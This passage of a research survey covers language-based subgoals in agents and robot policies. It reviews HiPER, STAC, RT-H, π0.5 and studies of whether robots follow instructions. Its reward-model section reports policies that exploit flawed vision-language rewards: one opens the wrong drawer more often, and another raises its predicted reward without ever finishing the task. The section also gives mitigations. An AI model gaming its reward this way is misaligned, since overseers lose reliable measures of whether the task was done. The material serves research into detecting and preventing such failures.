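Suppose someone asks a robot for a sponge and there is none in view. The language model might give the skill "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the skills' chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the robot chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%.

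The labels kept their meaning because each skill had been learned under its own label, and neither the skills nor the language model was trained on the success of whole tasks. But SayCan added each skill to the list of completed steps without checking that it had worked, so it could continue as if the robot were still holding a sponge it had dropped.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, a method that uses a language model to guide exploration. The model receives a text description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as "eat plant". A captioner then describes what the agent does, and the agent earns a reward if the caption is similar enough to a suggested goal. In Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, agents trained this way without the game's own reward reached more of its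 milestones than agents with ordinary exploration bonuses. In the main experiments, however, the captions came from the game's internal state, which a robot would not have.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, used a language model to help choose which of 256 textual goals an agent should practise in Craftax, a larger successor to Crafter. Before training, the model predicts which goals would help with others. Training then favours goals on which the agent is improving, especially if they are important or likely to help with other goals. The gains were largest when the aim was to learn one particular goal. The model affects how often the agent practises each goal, so a bad prediction wastes training time but does not change what counts as success.

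In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of the task, and had it write several reward functions as program code. They trained a policy with each function, kept the one whose policy did best, and returned the training statistics to GPT-4 for another round of revisions. The resulting functions outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Later systems use less computation. For example, CARD revises its code without running reinforcement learning again for each revision, according to Tayal and colleagues.

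Eureka chose among the reward functions using a separate, human-written score for task success, so a function that omitted part of the task description could still be chosen if the score omitted it too. Tayal and colleagues say that generated reward code must compile, run and reflect what the person meant. A computer can test the first two requirements.

### Subgoals that train along with the actions

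In these four systems, training on reward never changed the language model. More recent agents are themselves language models, and reinforcement learning trains them both to write subgoals and to act on them. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED's household chores, and in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

At each turn, a HiPER agent writes three things: KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and an action. If it writes KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal. With q = 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, m′ for the previous subgoal and m for the current one, the policy is

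π(q,m,a|o,m′) = B(q|o,m′) × I(m|o)^q × E(a|o,m)

where B makes the choice to keep or switch. I and E are the instructor and executor of a latent language policy, as in MiniRTS, but here a single network plays all three parts. When q is 0, the middle factor equals 1 because the agent does not write a new subgoal.

The reward arrives mostly at the end of the task, so training has to work out which of these choices deserve credit. HiPER learns two predictions of the return, one for choosing a new subgoal in the current state and one for continuing with the present subgoal. It treats all the turns under one subgoal as a single long step when it judges the subgoal, and judges the actions turn by turn within that step. The signal for the choice to switch is

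A = (q − β)(V_new − V_continue)

where β is the probability of switching. Suppose the agent has just washed a cup and its subgoal is still "clean the cup". If the predicted return is 0.8 with a new subgoal and 0.5 with the old one, and β is 0.4, switching gets a signal of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Keeping the subgoal gets −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, so either choice teaches the agent to switch more often in this situation.

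With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld and 83.3% in WebShop, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO, the best earlier method. To find out how much the subgoals contributed, Peng and colleagues also gave the subgoal format to older training methods. These are the success rates in ALFWorld with a smaller model:

| Training method | Ordinary format | With subgoals |
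|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, a standard actor-critic method. About half of its 27-point advantage over ordinary PPO comes from its format, and the rest from assigning credit separately to subgoals and actions. But the format does not help every method, and it made the untrained model perform worse.

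None of this training checks the subgoal against what the agent does. If the task is to clean a cup, and the agent writes "heat the cup" but washes it, the subgoal shares the credit for the success. HiPER uses joint reinforcement learning, which caused words to drift in translation and in MiniRTS. One difference is that its training penalises the model for moving far from its original word probabilities, but a similar penalty only partly prevented drift in the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues.

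Peng and colleagues describe the learned subgoals as meaningful and include example episodes. They also show that the agent came to keep a subgoal for several turns, but this provides little evidence about whether its actions fit the subgoal's wording.

### Keeping a subgoal for the right length of time

Even the timing of subgoals was unreliable in smaller models. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained HiPER on Qwen3-0.6B and found that it replaced a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. A subgoal that lasts one turn does little more than describe the next action. On another 15% of turns in ALFWorld and 11% in WebShop, the agent kept a subgoal that had already lasted at least eight turns.

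Their method, STAC, leaves HiPER's keep-or-switch choice in place and adds a small cost for bad timing:

A_STAC = A_HiPER − 0.1 c_short − 0.1 c_stale

Here A_HiPER is the switching signal after rescaling. The penalty c_short is 1 when the agent drops a subgoal after one turn, and c_stale is 1 when it keeps a subgoal that has lasted eight turns or more. Each is 0 otherwise. The penalties affect only the choice to keep or switch subgoals, so the task reward and the signals for subgoals and actions stay the same.

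With STAC, early switches fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and the average ALFWorld subgoal lasted 4.0 turns instead of 1.7. Success rates also rose:

| Model and benchmark | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The gain in ALFWorld was only 3.9 points on a Qwen2.5 model from the original HiPER study. The penalty for switching early seems to matter more than the other penalty. Qwen3-0.6B reached 89.2% in ALFWorld with that penalty alone, compared with 84.1% with only the other.

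STAC counts the turns an agent spends on each subgoal, regardless of the subgoal's wording. It does not penalize an agent that writes "heat the apple" and then spends four turns looking for a lamp, but it does penalize an agent that opens the fridge in one turn, completing its subgoal, and then moves to the next one.

One HiPER run also shows that the subgoals can matter little to the score. By the end of training, only 1.6% of the model's outputs had a valid format, so the program could hardly ever read its choice to keep or switch its subgoal. The model still completed 81% of the ALFWorld tasks.

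### Subgoals from a document or a separate planner

If the agent chooses sentences instead of writing them, the sentences at least stay grammatical. Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) tried this in *Select-to-Act*, using RTFM, a grid game whose documents contain information the player needs to defeat monsters. The document changes from game to game, so the agent can't memorise the answer. Every ten steps, a selector picks the most relevant sentence for an executor to act on.

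The selector learns from the predicted reward over those ten steps plus a small bonus for alignment, which is the cosine similarity between the sentence's vector and the average vector of the states the agent visited. The table compares the method with Reader, an earlier system that takes the whole document as input and plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

| Game | Reader | Select-to-Act |
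|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple language | 99% | 99% |
| One monster, natural language, shuffled sentences | 63% | 79% |
| Two monsters, simple language | 50% | 60% |
| Two monsters, natural language, shuffled sentences | 24% | 29% |

These win rates are averages over five runs, and the results in the second row varied a lot between runs. A planner with access to the true simulator won 83% of the games with two monsters, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

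The alignment bonus comes closer than any other part of this method to checking wording, and win rates fell when Zhang and colleagues removed it. But the networks that produce the sentence and state vectors train along with the agent, and no person specifies which sentences should match which states. A high cosine similarity could mean only that a sentence and a kind of situation often occur together. Much of an RTFM document states facts, such as which weapons defeat which monsters, and an agent can use a fact correctly in many ways. A better test would replace the selected sentence with a false one and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

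*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks for planning and acting. Its system, SuperIgor, uses a language model to extract a list of subtasks from the instructions for a survival game and predict which ones depend on others. The language model then writes up to 20 plans per instruction. The policy receives one step of a plan at a time and outputs DONE to move to the next, but it earns a reward only when it completes the whole instruction.

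Training starts with single-step plans. A subtask counts as mastered once at least 70% of the episodes that include it succeed, and the policy then gets longer plans with at most one unmastered subtask. After this stage, the researchers test how often the policy succeeds with each plan, train the language model to prefer the more successful plans, and repeat the cycle.

After two cycles, SuperIgor's agent completed 43% of instructions with one goal and 21% of those that combined several. Agents that received only the instruction completed 10–19% and 8%, while an agent trained on human-written plans reached 56–65% and 43%. Rewording the combined instructions barely changed SuperIgor's result (20%). After one cycle, success on single goals was 35% with both the dependencies and the gradual curriculum, but 6–8% when either was removed. With equal amounts of policy training, updating the language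 model raised success on new combinations of goals from 11% to 17%.

Volovikova and colleagues also made the test of success unusually strict. The agent must achieve exactly the requested goals and no others, so it can't succeed by doing everything that is generally useful. The result must therefore closely match the instruction. When a plan has only one step, the result must also largely match that step, because the plan and the instruction ask for the same thing.

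In longer plans, the agent could do all the work during the first step and output DONE for the rest. Using the same steps in many plans should discourage this, as it did with policy sketches. But the language model learns to rank plans higher when they work with this policy, much as the 2017 search selected descriptions that worked with its interpreter. If the policy does something useful that differs from what a step says, the plan can still move up the ranking.

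A formal language makes individual steps easier to check. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *TGPO*, a language model divides a household request into steps in English and translates each into a goal in PDDL, a notation for planning problems. The reward is

R = R_feasible × R_complete

where R_feasible is 1 if a planning program can find actions that reach every goal, and 0 otherwise. The planner's actions satisfy each formal goal by construction, at least in its model of the house. But the translation can still be wrong. "Put the toys away" might become a goal that only one toy be in the box, which the planner can easily achieve. R_complete, which scores whether the whole plan fulfils the request, might catch the mistake, but Liu and colleagues describe this signal as noisy for abstract requests.

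### Reward models that accept the wrong drawer

Outside simulation, usually no program can check whether a robot has achieved a subgoal. Researchers increasingly use vision-language models to judge this from camera images, but the models sometimes reward failures and mark down successes. In tests for *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have placed it on. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

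False positives are especially harmful in training, because the policy learns to produce more of them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a vision-language model's rewards for a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Checking the success rate reveals that failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that is easier to miss. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. They counted a "wrong-drawer failure" when the arm opened the upper drawer but not the middle one. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's measure of completion. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

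| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on scores from either of two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, made the arm better at its task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. A team that monitored only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer errors.

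The explanation is that a policy usually learns from a reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy changes the probability of each episode τ according to

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) e^{r(τ)/β}

so episodes that score above average become more common, at least when the penalty is strong. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The overall average was only 0.32, because in most episodes the arm achieved very little, and these must have averaged about 0.18. If every episode got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The value of β is only illustrative, but the result is close to what happened. Wrong-drawer failures don't have to score higher than successes to become more common. They only have to score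 higher than the failures they replace.

The usual test of a reward model also hides this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. Robometer had learned what opening a drawer looks like but not which drawer the instruction referred to. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to episodes in which the arm had opened the middle one.

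A stricter threshold for success can remove some errors. *VLAW* (2026) accepted an episode only if its model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings. A stricter threshold would probably not help with the drawers. Robometer's published training method ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, and in one set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this test, compared with 73% of successes. An instructor that used the same test to decide when a subgoal was finished would often move on with the wrong drawer open.

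Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated episode, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position and rendered the images again. In the new images, an arm that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have done nothing. Training on these scores raised success to 31.3% and left wrong-drawer failures at 16.0%, about the same as training on true completion. The real arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The method works only where a simulator can reset the objects, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names.

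They also propose a check before training, in which someone runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels the wrong-object failures and compares their average score with that of the episodes these failures could replace. In a task where the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, this comparison predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer then raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

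## Robot policies that act on subtasks written in words, since 2024

SayCan's robot could only choose from a fixed list of labeled skills. Newer robots have executors built on pretrained vision-language models. These executors can follow a wide range of short commands, so an instructor can write its own commands. Most of these systems learn both the words and the movements from demonstrations rather than from reward, which avoids the drift that joint reinforcement learning caused in MiniRTS. But a command can still be wrong for the task, or lead the robot to do something that a person reading the command would not expect.

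### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots, usually with a person operating them remotely. Each recording contains an instruction ℓ, observations o (camera images and joint positions) and the robot's actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

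max E[log π(A|o,ℓ)]

where A is a chunk, a short run of consecutive actions that the model predicts together. This is behaviour cloning, the method that trained the first MiniRTS agent.

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so engineers need a way to express movements as tokens. RT-2, a model from 2023, splits the range of each number in an action into 256 intervals and outputs the number of the interval. Tokens make training fast, but producing them one after another is slow on a moving robot. The π0.5 model therefore starts its training with tokens and later adds a smaller network that outputs continuous numbers. This network uses flow matching. It receives a mixture of a recorded action a and random noise ω,

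x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

with τ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict ω − a. If the recorded action is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the right prediction is −1.2 for every τ. When the robot acts, it starts from noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference in each of ten steps. A perfect network would add 0.12 each time and arrive at 0.8.

### Why the instructor can be slow

The π0.5 robot's motors receive new targets 50 times a second, but a plan rarely needs to change that often. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that slow planning and fast correction can work side by side as long as their outputs stay consistent. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), the instructor writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user says something, while the executor keeps moving the arm.

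Another reason for the split is that the demonstrations mostly have simple labels, such as "pick up the cup". An executor trained on them cannot handle a request for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, so the instructor turns the request into commands like those the executor was trained on.

### Phrases for small movements

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used very short commands for movements, such as "move arm forward" and "rotate arm right". Picking up a can and pouring from a cup are described in different words, but the movements are the same until the robot has hold of the object. Naming the movements lets the model use what it learns from one task in the other.

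A single model with 55 billion parameters first predicts a phrase z from the observation o and the task g, and then an action a:

π(a,z|o,g) = I(z|o,g) × E(a|o,g,z)

A program wrote the training phrases from the robot's motion data. It ignored small movements and listed the rest in order of size, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 phrases. Human labellers had been less reliable, partly because the camera angle misled them about direction. The program consistently matches each phrase to a movement, much as Jiang and colleagues' program matched sentences to the positions of balls.

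Belkhale and colleagues trained on 100,000 demonstrations and tested eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, ten times each. RT-H succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for RT-2, which goes straight from task to action. Replacing RT-H's movement phrases with unrelated codes made it much worse, but codes for automatically formed clusters of similar movements did only slightly worse than phrases, and did better on the jars. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from grouping similar movements, which words do well but automatic clustering can also do.

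Words also let a person correct the robot. If the arm is about to miss, an operator can type "move arm left", and the executor follows that phrase instead of the predicted one. With this help, the robot succeeded at nearly everything. Belkhale and colleagues then trained the model to predict the corrected phrases, using 30 episodes per task, and success without help rose from 40% to 63%. They also trained RT-2 on the same number of episodes in which an operator corrected it by steering the arm with virtual-reality controls. Its success fell from 25% to 13%, a drop of about ten attempts out of the 80 made with each method. The steered movements may have been too unlike the original data.

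### Hi Robot, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5

In Hi Robot, a high-level model sends a low-level policy commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", each covering one to three seconds. People divided demonstrations into short skills to create the training labels. A vision-language model then generated a request that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?", and the high-level model learned to predict the skill from the request. Some of these requests included restrictions such as lactose intolerance.

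The robots cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted both the user's request and the scene, so the score directly measures match with intent. When GPT-4o was the instructor, it at one point told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". Shi and colleagues report that their own system scored more than 40% higher than GPT-4o.

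Without an instructor, the executor often cleared the whole table when the user wanted only part of it cleared, even after training on the same invented requests. The evaluator had to guess what this version was trying to do, but the executor also put fewer objects in the right place. When an expert wrote the commands, the executor carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of Hi Robot's remaining errors were in the commands its instructor wrote.

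A single π0.5 model plays both parts. It writes a subtask m, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses its actions:

π(A,m|o,ℓ) = I(m|o,ℓ) × E(A|o,m)

RT-H's executor also receives the overall task, so it can compensate for a wrong phrase or ignore a correct one. The π0.5 executor never receives the request ℓ, so it gets information about the request only through m. The images may still suggest what to do, since a dirty plate beside a sink leaves few sensible options.

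People labelled the subtasks in the multi-step recordings. Expert users also steered a trained robot by choosing one subtask at a time, and their choices gave the model examples of good instructions for that robot. The robot then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in its training data.

Black and colleagues compared π0.5 with a model trained on actions but not on subtask labels or web data, and π0.5 did significantly better in mock homes. Leaving out only the web data made no significant difference there, which suggests that the subtasks mattered. These comparisons do not separate the value of writing subtasks while acting from the value of training on them.

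Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which a planning model sends a command, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", to a vision-language-action model. The second model can then write a smaller step for itself, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and a description of the movement. It did considerably better on tasks with several stages when it could write these steps.

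In eight longer tasks, some of which required a web search, the vision-language-action model made at most 44% of the possible progress without the planner, even though it wrote its own steps. The full system often came close to 80%. Results depended heavily on the quality of the planner's text. The failure rate from wrong plans or commands was 25.5% with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and 9% with the planner built for robotics. Failures to carry out a command fell less, from 13% to 9%.

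### Six ways to give a command

A clear command fails if the policy carrying it out does not recognise the named object. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an instructor wrote "Grasp the screw" and the robot picked up some corn. The instructor had the robot release the corn and repeated the command, but the robot picked up corn again. On the next two attempts, it picked up a mushroom. The instructor detected the mistake each time but could only give commands that named the object.

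Chen and colleagues therefore trained executors, which they call Steerable Policies, on six kinds of command:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- movements, such as "move left"
- paths for the gripper, given as a list of pixel positions
- points, such as "pick up the object at [x, y]"
- combinations of these

The training data came from Bridge, a collection of robot recordings with about 38,000 task labels. Vision models located the objects and the gripper in each recording. Gemini 2.0 then divided the recordings into subtasks and described each one in several ways, which produced nearly two million commands. In training, each frame is paired with a randomly chosen command that fits it, so the executor learns to make the same movement in response to a name, a direction or a position.

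To test the executor with good commands, the researchers first had a person write them, at most one every two seconds. When the person could choose any kind of command, the robot completed nearly every task. Among the individual kinds, movements worked best overall, while paths and points worked best for objects whose names were missing from the training data.

They then fine-tuned a vision-language model to act as the instructor. It wrote a reason and a command, and the executor followed the command for five steps. All the systems in the table learned from the same demonstrations.

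| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, given only the task | 50.5% |
| π0.5, given only the task | 61.3% |
| One model that writes its reasoning before acting (ECoT) | 77.5% |
| Steerable Policy, instructor writes only commands | 66.7% |
| Steerable Policy, instructor writes reasons and commands | 84.6% |

The standard errors are three to five points, so the lead over ECoT could be due to chance, but the lead over the policies given only the task is clear.

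In another experiment, Gemini 3.0 was the instructor, with no extra training. It received the earlier images and commands and wrote a new command every 20 steps. The tasks were longer, such as sorting food and stuffed toys into two pots. The robot made 84% of the possible progress when Gemini reasoned in writing and could choose among several kinds of command. Progress fell to 64% when Gemini could use only subtasks, and to 78% when it had the full choice of commands but no written reasoning. The choice of commands therefore helped more than the reasoning did.

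The executor sometimes does more than these commands specify. Given "move left" with an empty gripper, it usually moves left and down towards an object it could pick up. If it is holding something, it tends to move towards a place to put it. In the recordings, a robot moving left was generally on its way to do something, and the executor seems to have learned the purpose along with the direction. This makes vague commands more useful, but it can also cause mistakes, since "move right" could send the arm to either object when a carrot and a cube are both on the right.

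The instructor also adapts its wording to the executor. When a pointing command sent the arm to the wrong banana, Gemini switched to directions. Like the 2017 search over descriptions, it chose words partly by their effect on a particular executor, although here anyone watching could see the effect.

### A coach for training only

In *Hi Robot* and *Steerable Policies*, the robot needs an instructor whenever it works, whereas *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to collect training data. The researchers worked in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, on 18 multi-step tasks such as heating a mug. Their two policies completed 79% and 86% of single-step tasks but often stalled on longer ones. A policy would pick up the mug, for example, and then make no further progress. When the researchers restarted the policies from stalled states with the same instruction, 97% of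 attempts still made no progress in the next 320 timesteps.

When the instruction named the correct next step instead of the overall task, the policies were 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. Rewording the overall task had no clear effect, and naming the wrong step reduced success on the whole task, so the policies were responding to the instruction's meaning. Tao and colleagues conclude that a stalled policy has the skill it needs but has to be given the next step. But their figures imply that completion of the step rose only from about 3% to 13%, so the policies still failed in most attempts with the right instruction.

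The coach is a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Before each chunk of actions, it receives the camera images and a prepared list of the task's steps, and picks the first unfinished step. For warming a croissant, the list has separate instructions for putting the croissant in the pan and turning on the burner. If every step is done, the coach returns to the overall instruction.

Tao and colleagues ran the coached policy in 100 scenes for each task and kept the 694 runs in which the simulator confirmed that the task was complete. They replaced the step instructions in these runs with the overall task, then fine-tuned the policy on 20% these runs and 80% human demonstrations. The policy was a World Action Model, which predicts future video frames as well as actions. Fine-tuning changed only part of the network that predicts video, so any improvement had to come from better predictions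 of what should happen next. The table shows success over 1,080 episodes in new kitchens.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach present | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned on human demonstrations only | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with its own successes | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned with coached successes, step instructions kept | 51.7% |
| CoachSI, coach used images | 56.8% |
| CoachSI, coach used a text description of the simulator's state | 59.3% |

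The coach was more useful for generating training data than for instructing the policy permanently. With the coach present, the policy completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone, which would add about 15 percentage points to its success rate. Its overall success rate still fell, so the policy must have lost about 21 points on episodes it had completed alone. Some of these changes are probably chance variation between runs, but Tao and colleagues also observed the coach redirecting episodes that were going well. Keeping only successful episodes removes most of that harm from the training data.

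Success at filling a kettle rose from 18.3% to 70.0%, but 4 of the 18 tasks did not improve. The researchers fine-tuned only the World Action Model, so it is unclear whether an ordinary vision-language-action model would benefit as much.

### Reading and correcting the text

Once CoachSI has finished training, the robot no longer receives step instructions, so a person cannot inspect or change them. In the other systems, the text can help someone find a fault. After RT-H was trained on corrections, the robot often got stuck holding a packet of oatmeal. Its predicted phrase was still "close gripper", so the researchers could see that the phrase prediction was at fault and that they could correct it with "move arm up". In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a bottle slips from a humanoid robot's right hand, and the robot's next written step is to pick it up with the left, which an observer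 can read before the arm carries it out.

The text also lets people intervene without special equipment. When a user told Hi Robot "that's not trash", it put the bowl back down. But Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that if the arm overshoots after "move arm left", correcting it in words can take longer than steering it by hand.

None of these results comes from a study of ordinary users. An operator supplied RT-H's corrections, and the person commanding the Steerable Policies was meant to show the best performance an instructor could achieve. Hi Robot's evaluator rated the commands but did not have to rely on them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives qualitative evidence for its gains in interpretability. A direct test would be to have newcomers read a command and predict what the robot will do next. Someone who reads "move right" might not expect the arm to reach for a carrot. Chen and colleagues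 observed such behaviour in their robot but did not measure how often it surprises people.

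## Whether robot policies do what the instruction says

People can predict a robot's behaviour from its command only if the behaviour depends on the command. A robot that picks up a carrot when told to "pick up the carrot" may have picked up only carrots in that kitchen during training, and might do so again whatever the command. In 2026 several teams tested this by changing the instruction and leaving the scene alone, and many policies still did the task they had practised there. These policies had never needed the instruction to choose the right task during training. Most of them had learned by imitation, so this is a different problem from the drift that reward training causes.

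### When the scene gives away the task

Robot demonstrations usually come from a person repeating one task in one scene, so a policy can copy the actions without using the sentence, much as the MiniRTS executor could with routine orders. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much the instruction ℓ can reveal about the action a once the scene v is known:

I(ℓ;a|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

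The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. With one instruction per scene it is zero, so the policy can do just as well in training without using the words. With ten equally likely instructions per scene it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Lian and colleagues then trained a policy with the instructions hidden. On 24 household tasks in the simulator RoboCasa, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on π0.5, which was trained with instructions but tested without them.

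| LIBERO tasks | Trained and tested with instructions | Trained and tested without | π0.5, instructions removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.2% |

In the first three sets, each scene has a single task. In the Goal set, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that picked a task at random would be right about 10% of the time. The 97.4% in that row shows that these policies can learn to use instructions when the training data requires it.

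The third column shows only that the policies didn't need the instructions, since a policy given instructions might still have used them. The last column is more relevant to whether policies follow instructions. Without any instruction, π0.5 still did the expected task more than half the time wherever that task was clear from the scene.

Lian and colleagues see the same shortcut in more varied recordings of real robots, but the evidence there is weaker. Hiding the instructions raised the training error from 0.08 to 0.13, which they call comparable although it is about 60% higher. In an unfamiliar simulated setting, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the policy with instructions can't have been relying on the scene alone.

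### Changing the instruction in the same scene

A counterfactual test keeps the scene the same but gives the robot a different instruction that it could carry out there. Fang and colleagues built such a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. Some name an object that had only been in the background, some require several steps, and some name objects missing from the fine-tuning data. Each model attempted each instruction 50 times.

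| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the instruction | Completed the training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The first three models succeed at least 94% of the time on LIBERO's own instructions. Some of the new tasks are harder, so failures in the second column could mean that a model ignored the instruction or that it couldn't do the task. The last column is better evidence of ignored instructions, because a robot that completes the old task instead of the new one isn't having trouble controlling its gripper.

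Fang and colleagues also removed the object used in the training task and gave the same new instructions. π0.5's success rate on these tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. It could already do many of them, but had gone to the familiar object instead.

On a real arm, π0.5 was trained on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and, in most scenes, a single demonstration of each alternative. With three identical cups in a row and most of the demonstrations using the middle one, the robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials on the two drinks with fewer demonstrations. Lopsided data therefore does not always make the robot repeat the most demonstrated task instead of following the instruction, and this tendency seems to be stronger for positions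 than for visibly different objects.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the object named in an instruction. For example, in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" or another object the robot could see and reach. In the simulated scenes, all the objects also appeared in the training set. The movement and destination stayed the same, so inability is a much less plausible explanation for failure. Two of the four policies tested, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world action models, like the one trained with CoachSI.

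| Policy | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The two teams' results agree well where they overlap. In the part of LIBERO-CF that also swaps one object for another, π0.5 touched the named object in 11.4% of trials. Learning to predict video did not help either world action model choose the right object.

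### Where the instruction loses its effect

The policies do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal tasks and from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object tasks. On the Object tasks, however, the word that named the object hardly affected the behaviour. When they replaced only the nouns with random ones, such as "volcano" or "umbrella", π0.5 still fetched the original object and completed the task 96.6% of the time.

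The new name might also get lost inside the network. To check, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. The probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. But they used the numbers computed at the positions of the instruction's words, which included the object's name. The result therefore shows that the network keeps the word "milk" distinct from "ketchup", but not that it has connected "milk" to the carton on the table.

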